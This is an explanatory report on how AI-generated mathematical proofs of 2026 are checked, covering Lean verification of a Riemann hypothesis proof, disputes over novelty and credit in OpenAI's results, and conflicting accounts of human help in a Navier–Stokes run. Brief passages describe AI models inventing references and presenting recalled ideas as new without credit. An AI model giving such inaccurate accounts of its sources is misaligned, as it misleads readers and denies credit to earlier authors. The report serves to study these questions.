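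The note is the main source on who did what, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he set the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right setting for trying them on the real problem. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he writes.

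Alpöge's example starts from an analogue of Riemann's hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers, which mathematicians proved long ago. Sergei Stepanov's proof of the analogue counts solutions indirectly, by constructing a polynomial of modest degree that has a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so there can't be many solutions. This method is hard to carry over to whole numbers because it finds repeated zeros by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof imitates the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √X lifts in a row for primes up to X, or a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected the suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their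 chairs", and wrote that there were tens of such moments.

Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16, though he mentions months of earlier work with Claude. His account deserves some weight because he was there and describes specific contributions by both sides. But he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and benefits from a better story about it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), read the note partly as "a paean to Claude". He considered Alpöge perhaps the most adept person at getting new theorems out of AI, but didn't know how much of that was skill and how much was access to better models and more computing power.

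The proof itself needed no such allowances. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed, appeared on November 21 and went through Buzzard's questions in turn:

- The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year and a half earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
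- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was exactly Mathlib's.
- Several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted the exported proof. The export contains no runnable code, which rules out the kind of interference that metaprogramming allows.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo describes his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems relied only on the three standard axioms, and nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 declarations they depend on. Rubinstein used Anthropic's own programming agent, Claude Code, but he published the scripts so that others could repeat the tests, which takes a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization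 of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and the company lent him one with 96 processor cores.

The note's claim about the proof's length had no such check behind it. Alpöge had explained the missing paper by writing that the version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unreadable. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) and other reports repeated the figure. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted on November 23 that the number was a joke. The true length was about 60,000 pages. He had made the proof longer on purpose, because he found big numbers funny and didn't think he could produce anything readable anyway. The joke doesn't affect the theorem, but it's awkward that the one figure in the announcement that readers had to take on trust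 was false.

There was still no readable account. Rubinstein began one with the help of three AI systems, and by November 22 it had reached 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses. It proves none of the thirteen outright, so a reader must go back to the Lean code for those.

### Short certificates and long ones

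Alpöge's earlier success with Claude, on the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, was the reverse case. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point by a polynomial formula. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map undoes it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes the original.

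Refuting this takes a single map that has a constant determinant and that no polynomial map can undo. Anyone with a computer algebra program can confirm the determinant, and two points that the map sends to the same place show that nothing undoes it. Alpöge announced Claude Fable 5's counterexample in a social media post, which TechSpot reports attracted 40 million views. Readers could verify the result from the post without Lean, a panel of experts or any trust in Anthropic.

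Long before AI wrote any proofs, mathematicians argued over proofs that were too long to read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. Some mathematicians doubted a proof that no person could check by hand, and others accepted it but complained that it explained nothing. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal balls is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges, was also hard to check. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was right but could not vouch for all the computer calculations.

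Formalization ended both arguments about correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites the two projects as examples of how much proof checkers can verify, and of how much expert labor formalization once took. The Kepler formalization needed about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, by Hales's account. AI has cut that labor so sharply that for the Riemann hypothesis the formal proof came first, and a version that people can read has yet to appear.

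### Is an unexplained proof complete?

The remaining complaint, which some mathematicians also made about the four color theorem, is that a proof should explain as well as convince. Terence Tao anticipated a case like the Riemann proof in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay dated three months before Alpöge's announcement. He warned that mathematicians might soon face "a verified proof of a major result that no human understands". Tao treats verification as the second of five stages in solving a problem. The next three are a clear write-up, acceptance by mathematicians who have digested the argument, and a place in the standard theory of the field. He regards the last stage as the slowest and most valuable.

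Some critics think a Lean check is not enough even to verify a result. Tasmin Chu wrote on the day of the announcement, in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position* (2026), that Lean certificates alone cannot be trusted and that the real test is extensive peer review. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results that Lean has verified. But he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know a result is true until he has studied the proof.

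Chu's objection about trust is hard to sustain after several kernels have accepted the same export. Referees also miss errors, and they could not realistically read 60,000 pages. Friedman is right about what an individual knows, but his point also applies to most theorems mathematicians use. Few people who cite the classification of finite simple groups have read its proof, which fills thousands of journal pages. A Lean certificate at least comes with instructions for repeating the check.

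Chu has a better point when she writes that people were in some sense no further along than the day before, since many were already sure that the hypothesis was true and they still didn't know how to prove it. Even those most impressed by the result largely agree. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. Alpöge himself predicted that others would simplify the proof massively, and Rubinstein was already checking a shortened version on November 25. The proof leaves no doubt about the theorem, but it is unfinished as a contribution to mathematics because people don't yet understand its ideas, and that understanding is what most mathematicians wanted from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

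### What a checked proof leaves open

In their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities congratulate Alpöge on "Alpöge's proof" and never mention Claude. Someone who read only the statement would not learn that an AI had any part in the proof. This omission is not a fault, because the communities had checked the proof and not how it was found.

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. The permanent has the same terms as the determinant, but with every sign positive. A proof checker can confirm both proofs, but not that the two laboratories worked independently. The usual questions about human help and cost also remain open.

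Jiang and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings of reproducing such a result: rebuilding the formal proof, reconstructing its argument independently, and rerunning the process that produced it. Dozens of people have rebuilt the Riemann proof, and Rubinstein has begun an account of the argument. Rerunning the process would require the same version of Claude, a similar computing budget, and a record of what Alpöge told the model during the process.

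## Checks of novelty and credit against earlier work

People have to search the literature to find out whether a proof or its main idea has already been published, because a Lean check doesn't show this. The search is especially important for AI systems because they are trained on a great deal of published mathematics. A model may work out a proof, recall one from its training data, or combine recalled pieces in a new way, and the result can look much the same in each case.

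Asking the model often doesn't establish whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) explains that current models keep no record linking the text they generate to the documents behind it, and that they may invent references when asked for them. Mossel also describes how a false claim of novelty can arise without anyone lying: the model reports only that it searched and found nothing, and the user then announces the result as new.

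Outsiders can't search the training data either, since the major commercial developers don't publish it, though Mossel gives IBM's Granite models as an exception. Even with the data, a search could miss an earlier proof written in another language or in different terminology. Mossel concludes that, under current practice, nobody can refute claims of machine reasoning. That is true of the general claim that models reason, but anyone can refute a particular claim of novelty by producing an earlier paper with the same result. Confirming novelty is much harder, because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless it was thorough.

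### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

The best-known retraction began with a fairly careful statement. Mark Sellke, who later helped check the unit distance proof at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and said that all of them had been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

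Sellke's phrase referred to a list on a website, and Weil turned it into a claim about the state of mathematics. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that he marked a problem as open when he personally knew of no paper that solved it. GPT-5 had found such papers. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The original post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized.

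OpenAI could have avoided this mistake without an elaborate check. It already had the evidence against the claim, because the model's output consisted of references to published solutions. The search was still worthwhile, since it found papers that Bloom, who maintains the catalog, had missed. He called the model's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough".

### The ten Astra results

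The theorems OpenAI published on August 1, 2026, were new, and the dispute this time was over how much of the work others had already done. OpenAI wrote in its original announcement that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

One of the results concerns sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill a space of d dimensions. In 2003, Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published a method for turning a suitable function into an upper limit on the density. The function and its Fourier transform, which describes it as a mixture of waves, must each satisfy certain conditions on where they are positive or negative, and better functions give tighter limits. Astra's proof shows that the tightest limit this method can give is roughly 2^(−0.6044d) for large d. The previous record, from 1978, was roughly 2^(−0.5991d). In 1,000 dimensions the new limit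 would be about forty times tighter, ignoring corrections that grow more slowly.

The proof uses the Mellin transform, which rewrites a function of distance as a combination of powers of that distance. In this form, the Fourier transform becomes a reflection and multiplication by a known factor. OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, an account that an AI model wrote after reading the original chains of thought, introduces this step after describing a first approach that fell short.

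Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognized the step. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), he objected that OpenAI had presented it as the first innovation of the work, although he and Cohn had already studied the Mellin transform of such functions in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing* (2016). He wrote that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned their paper as the first result until OpenAI's publication overtook it an hour later. By August 16, OpenAI had not replied to Miller.

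He was right about the omission. In the manuscript of August 1, OpenAI listed 24 references for the sphere-packing chapter, including two papers that Miller co-wrote, but not the one from 2016. A later version apparently cites the 2016 paper, but only for a preliminary step, according to flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a post on a commentary blog that is very hostile to OpenAI.

It is less clear how much of the argument belongs to Cohn and Miller. OpenAI called the identity behind the step standard and cited a 1971 textbook for it. Cohn and Miller had applied the Mellin transform to the functions that matter in dimensions 8 and 24 and noticed unexplained patterns in its values. Astra used the transform to prove a limit for very high dimensions. Miller asked what could explain the similarity other than training on his paper, but the transform may be a natural tool for this kind of function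 that the model arrived at independently. Cohn and Miller deserved a citation in either case. Miller was "deeply impressed" by the theorem.

The dispute over non-sofic groups was different because OpenAI had cited the earlier work. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy. For more than 25 years, mathematicians knew of no non-sofic group, and Astra constructed one.

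The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Gábor Kun works, clearly explained how the proof builds on earlier work. Kun had shown that finite networks that approximate a certain rigid kind of group can be split, with small changes, into well-connected pieces called expanders. He and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology later showed that a good approximation on a single expander severely restricts any other group that commutes with the rigid one. Astra's argument contains a new method for matching the pieces and extracting a single expander to which the second theorem applies. A well-chosen group then violates the restriction, so no such approximation can exist.

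In the manuscript, OpenAI identified these two theorems as the main inputs to that part of the proof, so Francesco Fournier-Facio, the Cambridge group theorist, directed his criticism at the announcement. He told Scientific American that the papers, from 2016 and 2019, showed that human researchers had not reached a stalemate. People who read only the web page, without learning about Kun and Thom from the manuscript, would probably have concluded that the field had been stuck.

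OpenAI's sentence is literally defensible if partial steps don't count as progress "on the main result", because nobody had found a non-sofic group before and nobody had improved the sphere-packing exponent since 1978. But mathematicians usually solve hard problems through partial steps, and most readers would not have noticed that qualification. OpenAI later changed the text to say that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". According to flyingpenguin, the page kept its original date and had no note about the change.

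### Whether this was misconduct

Mathematicians give priority to whoever published a result first. They expect later authors to cite earlier work that they used, and work that overlaps closely with theirs, even if they found the result independently. Citations give credit and show readers which parts of a paper are new. An author who misses an earlier paper usually cites it in the next version, and colleagues rarely hold an honest oversight against anyone.

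Melanie Matchett Wood applied this distinction to the unit distance proof in May. She told Scientific American that she and her colleagues had recognized very similar ideas in the literature that the model had not credited. If a human had known about those results and left them out, she said, "that would be professional malpractice". Her judgment depends on the human having known about the results, so it is hard to apply to a model, which may have processed a paper during training without being able to identify it later as a source.

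Formal definitions of misconduct also usually require a guilty state of mind. Under US federal policy, plagiarism counts as research misconduct only if someone commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error does not count. The policy covers federally funded research, so it doesn't bind OpenAI here, but it is a reasonable standard for judging the accusation.

There is little evidence that OpenAI disregarded earlier work intentionally. Miller told Scientific American that it was doing so "in a deliberate way" and that the pattern pointed to misconduct. But in his own statement he suggested that OpenAI had been careless or that its model couldn't find the right citations, and wrote that he would like to believe the second. Neither explanation involves a deliberate act. It would also be strange to conceal a debt to Miller by leaving out one easily found paper while citing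 two others. Mossel uses the term "automated plagiarism" for misattribution that comes from the way models generate text rather than from anyone's intent. The term describes the harm to the earlier author well, but it can't support a charge that requires someone to be at fault.

Recklessness is harder to dismiss. By August, OpenAI had already withdrawn the Erdős claim, and Wood had warned publicly about AI's tendency to present every idea as its own. OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts with the model, so they could have run the search that Miller ran. Still, human authors commonly miss one reference in a chapter with 24 others. Miller stopped looking after the second page and inferred that the problem was systematic, but two pages are too few to establish that. "Careless" seems a fairer description of the sphere-packing chapter than "misconduct". The announcement is harder to excuse because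 it left out the recent work that the company's own manuscript included, but people don't usually call exaggeration in a press release research misconduct.

It is harder to say who should answer for such mistakes. The manuscript's title page lists OpenAI as the author and names no individuals. The company argued in its announcement that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent the work. It wrote that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and that "we take responsibility for their correctness". A spokesperson repeated this to Scientific American, adding that OpenAI met human mathematicians' standards and that small updates to the paper would follow.

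When Lean has checked the proofs, correctness is the easiest thing to take responsibility for. Human mathematicians also answer for the credit they give to others. Readers of a journal article can normally send complaints to a named author, but Miller could not find a contact address for the ten results. OpenAI can reasonably decline to list its employees as the discoverers of proofs they didn't find, but it could still name the people who checked the citations, and they could respond when someone like Miller writes.

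### What a good check involves

A novelty check should begin with specialists searching for earlier work. In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) assembled 29 open problems in algebraic combinatorics to test AI systems. They reviewed the literature by hand, consulted experts, and recorded the main references for each problem, but still claimed only that no solution was known "to the best of our knowledge". A claim of novelty also needs a date. While the paper was in preparation, Iraci and a co-author published a solution to one problem, and another team published a solution to a second.

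Cainelli and colleagues infer that the solutions can't have been in any model's training data because they are unknown. This goes a little too far, since the Erdős episode showed that a solution can be in print without the obvious expert knowing about it. The team's search makes an overlooked solution much less likely than a label on a website does, but it doesn't rule one out.

A literature search cannot cover unpublished work. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that Thom publicly questioned whether his private ChatGPT sessions had been included in the training data behind the non-sofic proof. Thom says OpenAI gave him a misleading answer, and the company had not publicly addressed his posts at the time of the report. His suspicion may be mistaken, but outsiders cannot test it without OpenAI's records.

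Laboratories should also state which steps they believe are new. Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, needed this information when he read another of the ten results, on quantum parallel repetition. In this problem, two players who share entangled particles but cannot communicate play many copies of a game at once. The goal is to determine how quickly their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least polynomially, and Astra's proof shows that it falls exponentially.

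In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen wrote that the new proof starts where his paper left off and uses techniques that are "probably known, in some collective fashion," to specialists in neighboring fields. He complained that the write-up explained routine material at length but introduced the crucial step deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. Although Yuen had spent years on the problem, he could not tell after a first look whether the main idea was new to mathematics or only to him. He asked to hear from experts who found the calculations familiar. A paragraph like the Rényi Institute's, which separated the earlier theorems from Astra's addition, would have helped a great deal.

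The people whose work a proof builds on also need time to object. Lijie Chen of OpenAI sent Yuen and a few others the write-up a couple of days before Yuen posted his comments, but Yuen was busy and hadn't read it when the results came out. Miller found the missing reference by the second page, so if OpenAI had sent the sphere-packing chapter to the living authors it cites and waited two or three weeks, one of them would quite likely have caught the omission. A laboratory worried about losing priority could post a dated preprint and delay the publicity.

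This is feasible for ten results but much harder for the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, which the company sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Specialists could not check so many papers by hand, so AI would have to do much of the searching. Mossel suggests using AI to screen for misattribution, provided that other people can audit the tools. The Erdős episode is encouraging because GPT-5 was good at finding old papers that contained the answer to a stated problem. Laboratories could ask a model to do the same for each important step of a new proof, and publish what it finds. Referees in First Proof, the outside test, also found uncredited borrowing, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI's own announcements.

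### New results from old ideas

A proof can be an important advance even if a check shows that every ingredient is old. Scientific American described the non-sofic proof as ideas pasted together from the literature, and credited the model with superhuman patience rather than a profound leap. Thom, whose theorem was one of the ingredients, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

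Other mathematicians soon used the result. The online encyclopedia MathWorld lists two papers from August, one by Fournier-Facio on a non-sofic group with an additional property and one by Kun and Thom on a further family of examples, and an October paper by Kıvanç Ersoy. Fournier-Facio had criticized the announcement more sharply than almost anyone, yet he was among the first to publish a follow-up. Such follow-up work is better evidence of the result's value than praise in a press release, since mathematicians don't usually extend a result that adds nothing to what they knew.

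Human mathematicians recombine ideas too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge's work on fluid equations builds on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Mossel's contrast between reasoning and plagiarism hardly accounts for a proof that combines two cited theorems with a new method, although much good mathematics is of this kind.

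Anyone judging Astra's ability also needs an accurate account of the earlier work it built on. The non-sofic proof is evidence that the model could get from Kun and Thom's 2019 theorem to a counterexample, which is a considerable feat. Readers who believed there had been no progress for a decade would have credited it with a much larger advance.

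## Prompts, transcripts and accounts of human help

A literature search can show how much an AI system's result draws on earlier publications, but not how much the people running the system contributed. They choose the problem, write the prompts and decide which outputs to pursue, and the finished proof may look the same however much of this they did. A full transcript would be the best evidence of their contribution, and the prompts alone would be the next best. For the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026, outsiders have had to rely mostly on the participants' later accounts, which conflict.

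### OpenAI's account

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which they call a blowup. The official description of the prize problem has four versions, labelled A to D, and proving any one of them solves it. Proving A or B requires showing that the motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Proving C or D requires only one example of a blowup, which may include a smooth outside force. OpenAI's system established C and D with a vortex that starts from rest, spirals inward and stretches out long and thin.

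The proof came from AI agents running on an internal model that OpenAI had been training since August 28. OpenAI wrote that its staff heard rumors on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and responded by trying the new model on all the open ones. They gave versions A and B of Navier–Stokes to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others. They also set some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. One group answered it in about 50 hours.

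The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave those agents the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while they used Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and share them, and the group that succeeded received this help. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, finished on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started.

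OpenAI volunteered all of this. By its account, the work was not autonomous in the simplest sense, in which someone types in a problem and waits for the answer. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the others, the staff redirected the effort with about 38 of the 88 hours left.

### Buckmaster's account

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on related equations, using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster spoke with OpenAI researchers twice on Sunday, September 6, and published his recollection of the calls late the next day. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* cautions that no independent process has tested either side's version of the private calls, so the following is one participant's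 account.

Buckmaster writes that OpenAI showed him a prompt and told him that the model had received only the problem statement. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had told Alpöge that there was "very little human input". According to Buckmaster, the account changed during the call as Bubeck's colleagues sent him corrections over an internal chat. In the revised account, a whole team had worked on the problem. The team had started with the unforced version and had set the model easier problems first, including Euler. Someone had used Codex to write the prompt that Buckmaster had seen, and the computing bill was enormous.

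OpenAI's announcement, published about half a day after Buckmaster's statement, confirms much of this list. If someone did tell him that the model had only received the problem statement, that was a poor description of the whole effort. TNW reports that Bubeck has confirmed sending the text message about "very little human input" and defends its substance. He says that the team could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics because nobody on it had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

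This is a good argument about mathematical help, since people without that expertise probably didn't supply the key estimate or the shape of the vortex. But someone who knows little about fluids could still see that one group has solved Euler and move thousands of agents to the neighboring problem. Bubeck may have meant only mathematical ideas by "human input", while Buckmaster meant everything people did. In that case both could be honest, but a reader who saw only Bubeck's phrase would still have underestimated the staff's part.

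The two men also disagree about credit. Buckmaster writes that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why Buckmaster would ruin his own career. Bubeck denies asking to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster could lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of the rewrite. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Bubeck had acted with integrity. The dispute shows that everyone describing the run had a stake in the description, but it doesn't show how the agents found the proof.

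### What only records could settle

Both sides accept that rumors about the pair's work prompted OpenAI to start. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the forced Euler result, and nobody disputes that OpenAI's system proved the Navier–Stokes result first. The table lists the main unresolved points.

| Question | OpenAI's account | Buckmaster's account | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
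| What did OpenAI know when it started? | Only rumors that two Millennium problems had fallen | News of the pair's progress had reached OpenAI | Dated staff messages |
| When did agents start on the forced versions? | Separate groups had the forced and unforced versions; no times given | Work started on the unforced problem and later turned to forcing | Time-stamped prompts |
| How much did people help? | Very little, mathematically | More than he was first told | Prompts, staff messages and agent logs |
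| Did the pair's drafts influence the model? | No | He does not know | Training-data records and account settings |

The second question is probably the most important for autonomy. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that a team already working on Navier–Stokes turned to forcing after it learned what he and Alpöge were doing. Few mathematicians were trying that approach. A hint as short as "use a force" could have saved the agents a great deal of searching without leaving a trace in the proof.

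There is an innocent explanation, however. Versions C and D already allow a force, so any agent working on them had a reason to try one. The method was also public. Quanta Magazine reports that both efforts relied heavily on papers by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed blowups by combining an infinite sequence of smooth solutions, or layers. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces can add up to a rough one. The remaining task was to keep the total smooth. OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found these papers on their own.

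The resemblance between the proofs is therefore weak evidence that anyone passed on Buckmaster and Alpöge's ideas. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, which adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. The Euler result counts somewhat in OpenAI's favor, because its agents solved the unforced version, which the pair had not solved.

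The source of the rumor is less clear. Altman said it came from the internet. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, found no such rumor online before September 4, and mentions another account that it came from private conversations. According to OpenAI, the agents finished on Saturday, September 5, after 88 hours, so they must have been running by the morning of September 2. Either Woit missed an earlier public rumor, or OpenAI heard the rumor privately, in which case the rumor may have included more detail.

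Even a rumor that someone has solved a famous problem helps, because people who hear it learn that the problem is within reach. Without such a rumor, OpenAI might not have spent millions of dollars on finding that out.

### The question of user data

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster writes that OpenAI told him, when he asked, that the model did not look up user data. When he asked whether the company had trained the model on their sessions, he got no answer. Two days later, OpenAI wrote in its announcement that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, although it considered this unlikely.

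OpenAI made a much stronger claim the next evening. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes its statement to the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. This covers the most important period, since the pair made their breakthrough in mid-August. But it covers only Buckmaster's prompts, and only two months of a roughly year-long project. OpenAI also doesn't explain in that statement what it had learned since the day before.

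The pair's account settings would be useful evidence. According to Axios, OpenAI says it does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. TNW lists the products and plans the pair used, along with the agents' logs, among the facts that would settle the matter.

The logs could show whether an agent had opened one of the drafts, but not what the model had already learned in training. Google DeepMind had the same problem with Aletheia, its agent for mathematical research. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe searching its reasoning logs to make sure that it had not copied a solution from the literature, but warn that it could still have reproduced something from its training data, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". Only OpenAI's training records could rule that out for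 Navier–Stokes.

### Where people can help

The Navier–Stokes dispute is mostly about prompts and direction, but people can also help after a model has produced its answers. They have at least five opportunities:

1. They choose the problem. OpenAI's staff chose Navier–Stokes twice, first as one of the open Millennium problems and again after the Euler result.
2. They hint at the direction of the answer, for example by telling the model to look for a counterexample. Giving opposite versions to separate groups, as OpenAI did, avoids the hint but takes more computing.
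3. They select among the outputs and discard the bad ones.
4. They correct mistakes, or tell the model where a mistake is.
5. They rewrite the result, which can mean anything from fixing the grammar to supplying missing steps.

When people select the correct proofs from an AI's output, their help is easy to overlook because it adds nothing to the proofs themselves. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran the AI agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. The agent, which checks its own answers, returned 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of them. They found that 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 relied on a reading he hadn't intended, often one that made the problem trivial.

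Those 13 answers alone would give a very flattering picture of Aletheia. People had to read its other answers to find these 13, some of which were already in the literature. The mathematicians also corrected minor inaccuracies in some of the solutions.

Rewriting an AI's argument can involve substantial mathematical work. For a paper on networks of repelling molecules, Aletheia gave Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo an outline with the crucial ideas, and the two mathematicians turned it into a rigorous proof. In some parts they kept only the agent's statements and proved them independently. This was nearly the reverse of the division of work people often imagine, in which a mathematician has the plan and a machine fills in the details.

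### A scale of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose rating AI-assisted results on two separate scales, modeled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The scale for autonomy has three levels:

- H, primarily human: people produced the core mathematics, and any AI contribution was minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof.
- C, collaboration: people and AI both contributed something essential.
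- A, essentially autonomous: AI produced all the core mathematics without any essential human intervention.

The significance scale runs from 0, for a result suitable as a student exercise, to 4, for a landmark of generational importance. Level 2 covers nearly everything professional mathematicians publish, and level 3 is for work that appears in the top five general journals. Feng and colleagues rated none of their own results above 2. In February 2026 they knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. Three months later, Jacob Tsimerman wrote that he would accept the unit distance proof for any journal.

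Two scales are better than one because they prevent a laboratory from using a theorem's fame as evidence of autonomy, or autonomy as evidence of the theorem's importance. By Alpöge's account, he and Claude both contributed essential ideas to the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it would clearly be a C. The Navier–Stokes result is harder to grade. If the agents produced all the mathematics, as OpenAI reports, the grade depends on whether moving agents and pooling their insights was "essential", which is unknown because nobody has published a run without those steps.

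The scale also gives little weight to selection. Feng and colleagues grade their Erdős solutions as A because people corrected only minor inaccuracies. The grade fairly describes where the ideas came from. But the work of picking the 13 good answers out of 200 is at least as important as the grade for judging what Aletheia can do without supervision.

Feng and colleagues therefore add a second tool, the human-AI interaction card, a short table that lists in order what people asked and what the AI returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. For a paper on certain constants in arithmetic geometry, the card has three exchanges. A person asked for the constants for one family of groups, then a second, then a third, and Aletheia solved each case correctly. A reader can see at a glance that the person supplied questions but no ideas. OpenAI's description of the Navier–Stokes run has almost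 enough detail to complete such a card, but the announcement doesn't quote the prompts, so readers can't check the description.

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, prefer to grade each stage separately. They ask who formulated the problem, how the AI took part in solving it, who verified the answer and who explained it to people. The AI can take part through a direct prompt, a long exchange with a researcher, or a harness that runs a search automatically. Under this scheme, Navier–Stokes would count as a problem that people formulated, a harness solved and a proof checker verified.

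They also put an asterisk on grades that they inferred from context, to separate them from those that the authors documented. Journalists could usefully do the same, because when a company has released no transcript, outsiders can only infer that "the AI did it alone."

Neither proposal uses percentages. Tian and Narayanan avoid them because time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps and originality would each give a different split between people and AI. Bubeck's "very little human input" has the same weakness. People surely wrote a tiny share of the text, since the agents exchanged millions of messages, but they made a larger share of the important decisions.

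### A proof released with its prompt

Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed more about a proof, announced on July 10, of the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that every network without a bridge, a single link that holds two parts together, has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. The company released the proof with the full two-page prompt.

OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* names the model as GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, but doesn't specify which version, how many runs the company made or whether other prompts had failed. The prompt also tells the model to use "multiagent v2", which is evidently part of the harness, but the document doesn't describe it, and there is no transcript.

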